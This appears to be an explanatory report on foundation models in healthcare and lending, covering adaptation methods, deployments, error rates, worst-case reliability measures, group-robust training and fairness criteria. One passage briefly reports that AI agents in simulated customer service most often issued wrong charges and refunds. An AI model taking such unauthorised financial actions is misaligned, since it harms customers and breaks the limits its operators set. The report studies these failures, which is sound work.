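# Foundation models in safety-critical medicine and finance: worst-case reliability, performance across groups, and assurance

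## How foundation models are used in medicine and finance

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks through further training or instructions. The best-known ones generate text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Others process chest X-rays, hospital records or card payments. Hospitals, device makers, banks and payment firms are now building on these networks to help diagnose disease, decide who gets a loan and stop fraud. Such a system can score well on average and still fail badly for some people, so a hospital or bank needs to know more than its average score before relying on it.

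An application's base model is the foundation model it is built on. The base model and the application usually come from different companies. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion document from the US regulator of medical devices, gives the example of one base model used in both a program that finds tumour tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the pathology report on the same sample. Such models are often trained on so much data that even their developers cannot know everything in it. A flaw in the base model can therefore reach a hospital through a vendor that had no part in creating the flaw.

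### Three ways of building on a base model

The method that takes the least computation uses an encoder, a network that turns an input into a long list of numbers (an embedding), with similar inputs getting similar lists. The developer freezes the encoder, leaving its weights unchanged, and trains only a small classifier on the embeddings. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records*, using the records of 73,181 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. They put the first 24 hours of vital signs, chest X-rays and radiology reports through separate encoders, joined the embeddings end to end and fitted a logistic regression (essentially a weighted sum) to predict death in hospital. One of the image encoders had trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays. Replacing it with a general encoder trained on 14.2 million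 everyday images made almost no difference to the predictions, which gives some idea of how well these embeddings transfer from one kind of image to another.

Further training changes the base model's own weights, though it need not change many. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the financial app Revolut trained on 24 billion events from 26 million user records. The researchers adapted it to each task by updating a set of weights only 2–4% of the model's size. This took between 12 hours and a few days, compared with a couple of minutes to fit a small classifier on the frozen model. In fraud detection, the further training raised precision, the share of flagged cases that really are fraud, by 24% to 31% over the frozen version. In credit scoring, it improved the model's overall ranking of borrowers by at most 2.4%.

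In prompting, the user gives a language model instructions and the facts of the case, and the model generates an answer without any change to its weights. Yu and colleagues also tried this. They converted each patient's record into text, added the X-rays and asked several models whether the patient would die during the admission, yes or no. The models they tested are now old, but the set-up has the same limitation with any model. A yes-or-no answer doesn't include a probability, so the hospital has no threshold it can adjust to make the system more or less cautious.

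Using a model for tabular data, such as TabPFN from the German company Prior Labs, is closest to prompting. The lender gives the model a table of past borrowers that shows whether each one defaulted, along with the new applicants, and the model outputs each applicant's probability of default. The model's weights stay fixed, and the table serves as the prompt.

### Current uses in medicine

After the FDA published a discussion paper in August 2026, MedTech Dive reported that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component and that none was generative. It is unclear from this count how many contain a foundation model, because a device can use one as an encoder for a classifier without generating content.

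Modella AI is developing a generative tool for pathologists that analyses tissue images along with clinical data and would affect the diagnosis. Aidoc and a subsidiary of the radiology group Radiology Partners are each developing generative software that interprets chest X-rays and drafts the report. A radiologist would work from that draft, and an omission in it could reach the treating doctor.

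Models of health records appear to be further from clinical use, judging by Yu and colleagues' work, which is a research benchmark. Intensive-care staff would use a mortality prediction to identify the patients most likely to deteriorate and treat them sooner. They would use a prediction of stays longer than three days to plan beds.

Limbic's clinical assistant, an AI voice agent, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone as part of an FDA pilot that lets companies collect real-world data without prior authorisation. The user is the patient, and the system affects the therapy itself. Much medical use also happens outside medical products. In a study that MedTech Dive cites, nearly a quarter of language model users reported using one for their mental health.

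### Current uses in finance

Some payment firms already use foundation models to act on live transactions. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of about 7 billion parameters that scores card payments for Ant International. Part of its early training used no fraud labels and instead trained the model to match the beginning of a user's, card's or device's history with a summary of what happened next. The developers then trained it further on each business's risk data while keeping the part that encodes links between users frozen, so the product combines two of the methods above. The company uses the score to help decide whether to intervene in a payment, and the whole process must finish within 250 milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to check the decision.

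The company tested the model on 30% of its platform's transactions between June and October 2026, randomly assigning each payment to the new model or one of two older ones. For about the last ten weeks, it used each model's scores to decide when to intervene, on at most 0.5% of payments. Chargebacks (payments reversed after a dispute) were 28% lower than under the older model built from decision trees. The company's headline figure, a 38% cut in losses, pools its payment businesses over all four months, including the first eight weeks, when none of the three models intervened. The 28% is therefore a cleaner measure of the new model's effect.

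Other large firms have built similar models. *TREASURE* (2025) describes Visa's, which also uses signals from the payment network, such as the codes banks send when they decline a card. According to the survey in *CADENCE* (2026), Visa trained its model on six billion card transactions to predict each cardholder's next one, and Nubank and Featurespace have also trained models on consumer transactions. Mastercard is training what it calls a large tabular model on billions of anonymised transactions.

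Creditplus Bank, a German car-finance lender, plans to use TabPFN to predict which private customers qualify for a car loan or lease. When Prior Labs (2026) announced the partnership, the model had not yet moved into production. PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026) describes a model that the US lender Affirm now runs at US checkouts. The model uses the order and timing of events in a person's credit history, and it has approved people whom Affirm's older models declined, including some with no standard credit score. It is a transformer, the same kind of network as a language model, but it may be too specialised to count as a foundation model.

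Lenders use language models to help with paperwork. Customers Bank, a US lender with nearly $26 billion in assets, announced a collaboration with OpenAI to use AI to collect documents and prepare credit memoranda, the internal papers that set out the case for a loan. PYMNTS's *Customers Bank Uses AI to Close Commercial Loans in 7 Days* (2026) reports that a pilot closed selected commercial loans in seven days, compared with the usual 30 to 60. If the bank selected simple loans, they would have closed faster than usual anyway. PYMNTS's *Mortgage Underwriters Get an AI Agent Assist* reports that the Canadian bank TD uses an AI agent to assist its mortgage underwriters.

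Accounting advisers interviewed for Thomson Reuters' *Banks are using AI to review loans* said in July 2026 that banks use AI to refresh credit scores and property values but do not typically let it decide how much to set aside for bad loans. Even when people make the decisions, AI errors in paperwork can affect them. For example, a wrong income figure can lead an underwriter who trusts it to make the wrong decision. Columbia DAPLab's *MortarBench* (2026) tests models on mortgage tasks such as matching payroll deposits to employer records. When used as a person would use a chatbot, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 gave exactly the right answer about 77% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 51% of the time. Newer models have since outperformed all three, and a lender's own system would add more checks.

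### Whether finance counts as safety-critical

A system is safety-critical if its failure can cause death, injury or other grave harm. Health care clearly fits this definition, and the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) surveys it alongside infrastructure such as transport and energy. It is less clear whether finance fits.

The argument against calling finance safety-critical is that money can be repaid. A bank can refund a payment, reopen an account or reconsider an application. Much of this is routine, and Han and colleagues calculate losses only after subtracting what the company recovers in disputes. But if a scan missed a cancer a year ago, nobody can undo the delay in treatment. Also, if every costly error counts as a safety failure, the term "safety-critical" no longer distinguishes the systems that need the most care.

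The money lost is often the smaller part of the harm. Later compensation does not undo the harm to a family that loses its home or a shop that closes because a bank froze its account. Compensation also depends on someone discovering the mistake, and applicants whom a lender wrongly refuses rarely find out. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) explains that estimates of default also affect how much capital a bank must hold and how much it sets aside for losses. If a model understates defaults across a whole loan book, the bank has too little set aside to absorb its losses, and a bank failure hurts depositors and employees who had nothing to do with the model.

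Most financial errors, such as a declined card at a café, do no lasting damage, but the worst can. Medicine also has low-stakes uses, such as the wellness tips that the glucose-sensor company Dexcom produces with generative AI. It therefore makes more sense to classify individual decisions as safety-critical than whole sectors, based on whether the worst plausible error would cause damage that later payment could not undo. Mortgage decisions, account freezes and the models used to set bank capital meet that test, so "safety-critical" can reasonably cover them. Most small card payments do not, and neither does product recommendation, another task on which Revolut tested its model.

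### The four counts behind a score

Most of these systems output a number, such as a 20% risk of disease, and somebody has to choose the decision threshold, which is the number at which to act. Suppose a hospital runs a model on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a disease. The figures below are invented. The last column gives the same four cells for 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 100 would default.

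| Cell | Threshold 20% | Threshold 10% | Patients | Loan applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | 80 | 90 | Ill, and flagged for treatment | Would default, and refused |
| False negative | 20 | 10 | Ill, and missed | Would default, but approved |
| False positive | 90 | 180 | Healthy, but sent for tests | Would repay, but refused |
| True negative | 810 | 720 | Healthy, and left alone | Would repay, and approved |

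Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model detects. At the 20% threshold, it detects 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the model wrongly flags, which is 90 of 900, or 10%. Lowering the threshold to 10% without changing the model raises sensitivity to 90% and doubles the false positive rate to 20%. Ten more patients get treatment, and 90 more healthy people go through tests. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the disease and the tests.

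Plain accuracy is a poor guide here, because the model is right about 890 people, or 89%, at the 20% threshold, while a model that flagged nobody would be right about 900. The same problem arose in the intensive-care study, where Yu and colleagues encoded patients' vital signs with Moment, a general-purpose foundation model for time series, and with a conventional network they trained on the hospital's own records. Accuracy was similar, at 88.8% for Moment and 91.0% for the conventional network. But the chance that the system ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived (AUROC, or AUC) was 73% with Moment and 88% with the conventional network.

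A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens, so that among people to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20% have the outcome. A model can rank people well and still be poorly calibrated. Baesens and colleagues compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data, and TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers best, with an average AUC of 0.764 against 0.750 for CatBoost, the strongest conventional method. But it understated the average default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, or about 14 unexpected defaults for every 1,000 borrowers. Logistic regression, a much older method, was off by only 0.08 points. TabPFN-3's bias matters little to a lender that only wants to rank applicants, but a great deal to a bank that uses the probabilities to manage its risk. Banks can correct the bias with a separate recalibration step if they check for it.

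Some firms set the threshold by capacity instead of probability. Ant International flags the riskiest 0.5% of payments. At that threshold, the new model's sensitivity to fraud was 29.8%, compared with 7.4% for the older tree model. This is a large improvement, but about seven in ten fraudulent payments still go unflagged. Revolut's researchers released only relative gains, for commercial reasons, so the share of fraud their model misses cannot be calculated. They reported that their largest model raised fraud sensitivity by 64.7% over the existing system, which could mean a rise from 10% to 16% or from 50% to 82%.

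Errors also harm different people in the two sectors. In medicine, both kinds of error harm the patient first. In lending, the lender sets the approval threshold and loses money when an approved borrower defaults. When it refuses someone who would have repaid, it loses some interest, and the applicant may be unable to buy a car or a home.

Ordinary records do not fill all four cells, either. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot count its false positives directly. A hospital struggles to count false negatives, because patients the model does not flag may go home without further tests, and missed cases are discovered later or elsewhere. In the first eight weeks of its trial, Ant International avoided the problem by having all three models score payments without acting on the scores, then waiting to see which payments turned out to be fraudulent.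 A hospital can also run a model without acting on its output, but a lender would have to approve people it expects to default to find out whether they would repay.

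## What worst-case reliability means and why it is demanded

Worst-case reliability can mean how well a system performs for the people it serves least well, how good its worst answers are, or how well it handles inputs someone chose to make it fail. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a hospital or bank that asks for worst-case evidence has to specify which kind it wants.

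### Five measures of failure

Each measure starts from a loss, a number for how bad an outcome is. The loss can be 1 if the model misses a disease and 0 if it detects one, or it can be the money lost on a loan. Repeated answers usually get a score instead, where higher is better. The figures in the table are invented.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | L = (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ) / n | A model misses 290 of 5,000 patients, so L = 5.8% |
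| Worst-group loss | The largest L_g, where L_g is the average loss in group g | Miss rates are 4% in one group and 40% in another, so the worst-group loss is 40% |
| Expected shortfall | The average of the worst share α of losses | Of 100 loans, 95 lose nothing, three lose $10,000 and two lose $50,000. The average loss is $1,300, and the average of the worst 5% is $26,000 |
| Worst of k answers | The smallest of the scores s₁, …, s_k, averaged over questions | Each answer is right 95% of the time, independently. All 16 are right 0.95¹⁶ = 44% of the time |
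| Worst adversarial input | The largest loss ℓ(x′) over all permitted changes from x to x′ | A model classifies 95 of 100 payments correctly, but permitted changes could flip 30 of those, so the loss is 35% |

An average weights each group by its size in the data. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), which groups patients by the tests they have had, points out that these sizes depend on how often doctors ordered each combination of tests. If doctors change their habits, the average changes, even if the model performs as before in every group.

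Expected shortfall needs some care with yes-or-no outcomes. If a model misses 5.8% of patients, then the worst 5% of outcomes are all misses and the expected shortfall is 100%, which is also true of any other model that misses at least 5%. Li, Namkoong and Xia, in *Evaluating model performance under worst-case subpopulations* (2021), avoid this by first working out the expected loss for people with given traits, such as age and race, and then averaging over the worst share of people. They show that the result equals the loss of the worst possible subpopulation of that size. In symbols, with μ for a person's expected loss, it is the smallest value over all η of

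η + (1/α) × average of max(μ − η, 0).

The best η is the cut-off where the worst share begins. Suppose 95% of patients have a 4% chance of a miss and the other 5% have a 40% chance. For the worst 10% of patients, η is 4%, and the formula gives 4% + (1/0.10) × 0.05 × 36% = 22%. This matches the direct average, since half of that worst tenth face a 40% risk and half face 4%.

The adversarial measure depends on which changes to the input are permitted. Without a limit, every model would fail completely, since someone could replace a scan with a blank image. Fraudsters have a motive to search for inputs that fool a payment model, whereas few people want to fool a tumour detector. Harmless variation can still cause problems in medicine, though. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that even strong language models changed their triage advice when a patient's message was reworded in ways that made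 no clinical difference.

Improving a model on one measure of reliability often doesn't improve it on others. Stanford researchers evaluated more than 500 image models on three tasks, including cancer classification, in a project funded and summarised by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Almost every change to training improved only one of the five reliability measures they used. The main exception was starting from a pre-trained model, which improved several. That is encouraging for foundation models, which are pre-trained, but a hospital still has to test for the failures it cares about.

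### The worst of several answers

The 44% in the table assumes that every question is equally hard for the model. If the model instead always gets the same 95% of questions right and the other 5% wrong, its average and its worst-of-16 score are both 95%. With independent answers, any model averaging 95% has a worst-of-16 score between 44% and 95%. A low score means that its errors are partly random, so asking again may expose them. A score near 95% means that the model gets the same questions wrong each time, so asking again won't help. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) found this second pattern in small models answering clinical questions: some gave stable answers that were clinically wrong, which would mislead a doctor who took the repetition as a sign of confidence.

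OpenAI included a worst-case test in HealthBench, its 2025 benchmark of medical conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the company worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries on 5,000 conversations with about 48,000 grading criteria, and GPT-4.1 graded the responses. The worst-case test is based on the least helpful response a model gives. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the version in a UK government library of AI tests, includes an example in which a woman with diabetes asks about starting insulin. An answer can earn up to 22 points, including 7 for safety monitoring instructions, and loses 8 for made-up clinical information. Suppose a model answers three times. Two answers earn full marks, and the other omits the monitoring instructions and invents a clinical detail, so it gets 7 of 22 points, or 0.32. The model's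 average score is 0.77, but its worst-of-three score is 0.32. OpenAI reported that its newer models had improved greatly on the worst-case test but said there was more to do.

In *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 2,069 clinical questions and weighted errors by severity. Life-threatening errors, such as missing a lethal drug interaction, counted five times as much as the mildest ones. The models scored 57.2% on average overall and 54.7% on safety, but these averages do not show how bad a model's worst answer to a question can be. The models date from mid-2025, and there are reasons to treat the exact figures with caution. The lead author works for Medlinker, which makes the top-scoring model. The preprint also gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet just 0.06 for recognising life-threatening symptoms,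 compared with 0.98 for Medlinker's model. Inspect Evals found that the same Claude model scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 on HealthBench, so something in the preprint's set-up or grading may have gone wrong.

Grading errors matter more in a worst-of-k score than in an average, because a single wrongly low grade can determine the score. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of good answers at random, a perfect model will pass all 16 of 16 attempts only 72% of the time. Graders also differ. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60 on HealthBench in the original results, but about 0.51 when Inspect Evals used a different grader model on a sample of 250 conversations.

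Newer HealthBench results reported in the press are averages. In April 2026, *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, in Becker's, reported that GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional, against 43.7 for physicians. About a third of the examples came from physicians trying to find the models' weaknesses, which makes a high score harder to achieve, but the score is still an average over questions.

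More recent evidence on repeatability comes from agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using software tools. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. Accuracy rose a great deal over that period, but consistency between runs improved little. In simulated customer service, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. *CausalDS* (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, with ten attempts at each of 45 data-science tasks. On tasks with a right-or-wrong outcome, its chance of succeeding every time was close to its chance of succeeding at least once. Two weaker models, GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B, were much less consistent. When a task asked for a range instead of a single figure, however, Astra's worst answers got considerably worse over repeated attempts.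 The strongest models may now be fairly repeatable on some tasks, but a hospital cannot assume this carries over to triage or prescribing.

Measuring repeatability takes many runs. *Learning on the Job* (2026) uses a banking benchmark where a task counts only if the agent solves it in all k runs. The usual estimate of this score is the share of all possible sets of k runs, drawn from those recorded, that contain no failure. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs, and its estimated chance of eight successes in a row is 2.2%. But if its true success rate were 80%, the chance would be 0.8⁸, or 17%. One more success in the ten runs would have raised the estimate from 2.2% to 20%, so ten runs are far too few to estimate the chance of eight successes in a row.

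A pass-or-fail score can also miss differences in what a system does from one run to the next. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran small open models five times on each clinical task, changing nothing between runs. At its more random setting, the larger model placed an order, such as a test or a prescription, in at least one run on 43 tasks. The orders differed between runs on all 43, and on 26 the model sometimes placed no order. On 22 of the 43, every run failed, so the score did not show these differences. This model passed only 18% of its runs, and larger models may behave much better. But a hospital would want to know whether a failing system omits a drug or orders the wrong dose.

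### Choosing between three models

Suppose a hospital has 5,000 patients with a disease, of whom 4,750 are in group A and 250 in group B. It can choose between three models with the same false positive rates.

| | Sensitivity, A | Sensitivity, B | Missed, A | Missed, B | Missed, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 96% | 60% | 190 | 100 | 290 |
| Model 2 | 94% | 94% | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Model 3 | 92% | 92% | 380 | 20 | 400 |

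Model 3 is easy to reject. It treats the groups equally, but so does Model 2, which detects more cases in both.

Model 2 is the better choice in most circumstances, although a hospital that cares only about the total number of missed cases should choose Model 1, which misses ten fewer. Switching from Model 1 to Model 2 means 85 fewer missed cases in group B and 95 more in group A, so a hospital should prefer Model 2 if it gives a missed case in group B over about 12% more weight than one in group A. The switch lowers the chance of a miss from 40% to 6% for a patient in group B and raises it from 4% to 6% for a patient in group A.

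Model 1's lead disappears if group B makes up more than about 5.6% of the patients instead of 5%, which could easily happen at a hospital in another part of town. If the figures came from separate test samples of this size, chance alone could produce a gap of ten cases, but it could not plausibly produce the gap in group B.

The hospital might do better still by using Model 1 for group A and Model 2 for group B, which would miss only 205 patients. Staff would need to know each patient's group when they use the model, which is simple if the groups are two types of scanner but much more contentious if they are ethnic groups. The best choice could also change if the disease were far less dangerous in group B.

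### The argument for worst-case standards

The case for requiring good worst-case performance, as well as a good average, rests on four premises:

1. Some harms cannot be undone.
2. A gain to one person does not repay a loss to another.
3. Errors cluster in particular groups or kinds of case.
4. An average can hide those clusters.

Irreversible harm is a reason to assess severe errors separately. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because otherwise an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look good. They note that US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. This reasoning applies less to errors that a person can catch in time, and they recommend stricter requirements for systems that act without human review.

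But delay can also cause irreversible harm. Suppose the hospital's doctors currently miss 10% of cases in both groups, or 500 patients a year. If the hospital waits a year for Model 2 instead of using Model 1 now, it misses 210 more patients. This is a serious objection to demanding a perfect worst case before any use. It is a weaker reason to use Model 1 on everyone, because missed cases in group B would rise from 25 under the doctors to 100. The hospital could use Model 1 for group A now and leave group B to the doctors, missing 215 patients in total. If nobody can tell who is in group B, the hospital faces a trade-off between helping most patients and harming a few.

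As the example suggests, models should be compared with existing practice. Doctors also make mistakes and disagree with each other. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models' ratings of preventive measures varied much less than physicians' ratings. But the comparison has to cover the worst cases as well as the average, and most existing comparisons don't. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers to medical questions, so HealthBench may favour the models. A shared model can also repeat the same mistake everywhere it is used, whereas human errors may be spread across many doctors with different habits.

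The premise about gains and losses is the most disputed. If a model saves 285 people in group A and fails 75 in group B, the 75 gain nothing in return. Li and colleagues connect their measure to the philosopher John Rawls' difference principle, which favours the arrangement that is best for the worst-off group. Taken literally, the principle would approve a change to Model 1 that raised group B's sensitivity from 60% to 61% while lowering group A's from 96% to 90%. That change would save two or three more people in group B and miss 285 more in group A.

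Another objection is that someone who did not know which group they belonged to might prefer Model 1, because their chance of a miss would be 5.8% with Model 1 and 6.0% with Model 2. One reply is that real patients belong to a group, and those in group B have no reason to accept a 40% risk just because the average is good. This seems right when the added risk to others is small, as it is here, but it does not justify unlimited added risk. A sensible rule would give extra weight to the worst-off group, or set a minimum standard for it and then reduce total harm, without giving it absolute priority.

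There is good evidence that errors can cluster. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a model to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photos where waterbirds usually appeared over water. It was right 97.3% of the time on average but only 60.0% of the time in its worst group. The researchers built the dataset to contain this shortcut, so the result doesn't show how often such gaps occur. Li and colleagues found that the errors of a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin differed across combinations of age and race in ways that looking at age or race alone did not show. In Wang and colleagues' medical tests, scores were 13.3% lower in high-risk scenarios.

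Similar averages can hide a large difference between models in one group. Model 1's overall sensitivity is 94.2% and Model 2's is 94.0%, but their sensitivities in group B differ by 34 percentage points. This alone supports only publishing results for each group. The case for a minimum standard also depends on the other premises.

Critics can also object that the absolute worst case has no bound, because every imperfect model fails completely on the group made up of all the people it fails. Any standard that counted this group would reject every model, so a workable one has to limit which groups count. Li and colleagues set a minimum size. For the warfarin data they suggest 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. They also ask how small a group can get before its loss may exceed an acceptable level. If the hospital accepts a miss rate of up to 10%, Model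 1 meets the standard only for groups containing at least 30% of patients, since a smaller group could include all of group B and too few others to bring the miss rate down to 10%. Model 2 meets it for both groups at any size.

The premises therefore support requiring a minimum level of performance for groups above a stated size, but not maximising the worst result regardless of the trade-offs. The hospital judges this minimum against the care those groups get now.

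### Training for the worst group

Developers can also build a worst-group standard into training. The best-known method is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks in 2019. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, θ, to minimise the average loss, whereas group DRO minimises the largest group loss, max L_g(θ). Applied to the three models above, this criterion would select Model 2.

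The procedure works as follows:

1. Label every training example with its group, and give all groups equal priority, with the priorities adding up to 1.
2. Draw an example from one of the groups and calculate the model's loss on it.
3. Multiply that group's priority by e^(step size × loss), then rescale all the priorities so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the model's weights to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's priority.
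5. Repeat from step 2.

For example, suppose two groups each start with a priority of 0.5, their losses are 0.2 and 1.2, and the step size is 0.1. After one update for each group, the priorities are about 0.475 and 0.525. If the second group keeps doing worse, its priority keeps rising and the model learns more from its examples. This method adds less than 5% to the training time.

Group DRO needs group labels during training because it assigns priorities to groups, but it doesn't need them once the model is in use. Giving small groups more weight is a cruder alternative, since a small group isn't always a hard one. On a language task, this weighting gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO.

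Group DRO also needs strong regularisation, meaning measures that stop a model from fitting its training data perfectly. A large network can memorise every training example, including the 56 photos of waterbirds on land among the 4,795 in the bird dataset. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, which leaves group DRO little to improve, although the model still fails on new examples. When models were trained to recognise hair colour in celebrity photos, group DRO with standard settings had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, the same as ordinary training. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, group DRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training 37.8%, while average accuracy was 93.5% with group DRO and 95.8% with ordinary training. The stronger penalty did not help on the language task, where stopping training early worked instead.

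Recent work has kept the basic method and tried to fix its weaknesses. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) stresses that group DRO needs labels for all the training and validation data, which hospitals and lenders often lack. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes a variant that also weights individual examples within each group, for cases where the labelled groups do not match the shortcuts a model learns. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses a framework that adapts, during training, how far the priorities may move away from equality.

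Another approach adjusts the model's output without retraining it. A diagnostic system can give a list of possible diagnoses instead of one, with the list long enough to include the right answer for, say, 90% of patients. The share of patients whose list includes the right answer is called coverage. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) compared the two approaches and found that adjusting the lists improved coverage in the worst group more than group-robust training did. This suits a hospital that buys a model it cannot retrain. However, some groups may get longer, less useful lists, and the paper cites a proof that it is not generally possible to equalize both coverage and list length across groups.

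How useful group DRO is for a foundation model depends on how the developer adapts the model. Sagawa and colleagues further trained pre-trained networks, as many developers do now, but their networks were tiny by today's standards, so the size of the gains may not carry over. If the encoder is frozen, a developer can apply group DRO to a small classifier trained on its outputs. That classifier is less able to memorise the data, which should ease the need for regularisation. But if the encoder has already discarded the details that matter for group B, reweighting cannot recover them. Prompting involves no training, so group DRO cannot be used, and the hospital or bank has to choose a different model, change the instructions, or send the affected cases to a person.

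## What it means for a model to perform equally well across groups

A model can perform equally well for two groups on one measure but not on another. It might find the same share of tumours in men and women but flag twice as many healthy women as healthy men for biopsies. Whether that counts as equal performance depends on which errors one compares.

### Five definitions

The formulas use the four counts from the first section: true and false positives (TP, FP) and true and false negatives (TN, FN).

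| Criterion | Requirement | Error it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) is the same in every group | Missed cases |
| Equal false positive rates | FP / (FP + TN) is the same in every group | False alarms among people without the condition |
| Equal predictive value | TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged people who have the condition, is the same in every group | Flags that are less reliable in one group |
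| Calibration within each group | In every group, 20% of the people with a stated risk of 20% have the outcome, and likewise for every other risk | Risks set too high or too low for a group |
| Minimum standard | Every group reaches a set level, such as 85% sensitivity | Error rates above the limit in any group |

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines "equalized odds" as equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates across groups. It also proposes a weaker criterion, "equal opportunity", which for loans means that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group. If the model predicts default, this is the same as equal false positive rates.

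A calibrated model can still have different predictive values across groups, as Chouldechova (2017) explains in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Suppose a hospital flags everyone with a risk above 25%. In one group, half of the flagged patients have a 30% risk and half have a 70% risk, so the predictive value is 50%. In another group, all the flagged patients have a 30% risk, so the predictive value is 30%. Every stated risk is correct, but a doctor who sees only the flag cannot tell a patient with a 30% risk from one with a 70% risk.

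A minimum standard does not compare groups with each other. Sensitivities of 99% and 86% both meet a minimum of 85%.

### Which errors matter most

In a cancer screen, a missed tumour may go untreated until it is too late, while a false alarm usually leads to another scan or a biopsy. Sensitivity therefore matters most. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses cancer screening as its example of when to compare sensitivity across groups.

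Missed cases are also the worst error for a sepsis alert, because early treatment of this reaction to infection saves lives. But an alert only helps if staff act on it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested a model from the health records company Epic on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. The model makes new predictions throughout a patient's stay, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found about 24 false alerts for every true one, counting each prediction separately. Epic's model is a conventional one built from decision trees, but a foundation model would have the same problem. A hospital should therefore compare sensitivity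 across groups first and then predictive value, because staff may learn to ignore alerts for a group if most of them are false.

The model's performance also varied between the four health systems. Sepsis was less than half as common among the patients studied at MetroHealth in Cleveland as at the University of Michigan. MetroHealth's alerts were still right more often (20% against 13%), because its false positive rate was 4% instead of 17%. Reaching 60% sensitivity took a threshold of 14 out of 100 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Georgia. Each site had tuned the model on its own patients, and a single threshold would probably have produced very different sensitivities across the sites.

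For a loan applicant, the worst error is usually being refused a loan they would have repaid, so the false positive rate matters most for the decision to lend. Calibration matters most for setting the interest rate. If a model overstates a group's risk, people in that group pay too much interest, and if it understates the risk, some of them take on debts they cannot repay. Lenders can also check calibration among approved borrowers, but they cannot count false positives directly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar case for calibration in medicine when a doctor reads a risk score and applies one threshold to everyone.

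A fraud block penalises the customer, so the false positive rate matters most here too. *FairGBM* (2022) describes a bank that allowed its model to block at most 5% of legitimate applicants for online accounts, and the researchers compared this rate across age groups. About 1% of applications were fraudulent, so out of 10,000 applicants, the limit would allow 495 wrongful refusals. At that limit, 83% of the people refused would be legitimate even if the model caught all 100 fraudsters. *Turning the Tables* (2022) notes that holding a bank account is a basic right in the European Union, but that a few percentage points of lost performance can cost a bank millions in fraud.

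### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose a condition affects 20% of one group and 10% of another, and a model has 80% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate in both.

| | Higher-risk group | Lower-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With the condition | 200 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Predictive value | 160 / 240 = 67% | 80 / 170 = 47% |

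The error rates are identical, but a positive result is right 67% of the time in the higher-risk group and 47% in the lower-risk group, because the lower-risk group has fewer true cases and more healthy people who can get a false positive.

Chouldechova showed that better engineering cannot generally remove this conflict. If p is the share of a group with the condition and PPV is the predictive value, then

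false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity.

If the predictive value is the same in two groups but p differs, the groups cannot have both the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate, unless the model makes no false positives or finds no true cases. In the example, the lower-risk group would need a false positive rate of 4.4% to reach a predictive value of 67% with the same sensitivity. It would be easier to equalise the predictive values at 47% by wrongly flagging another 100 healthy people in the higher-risk group.

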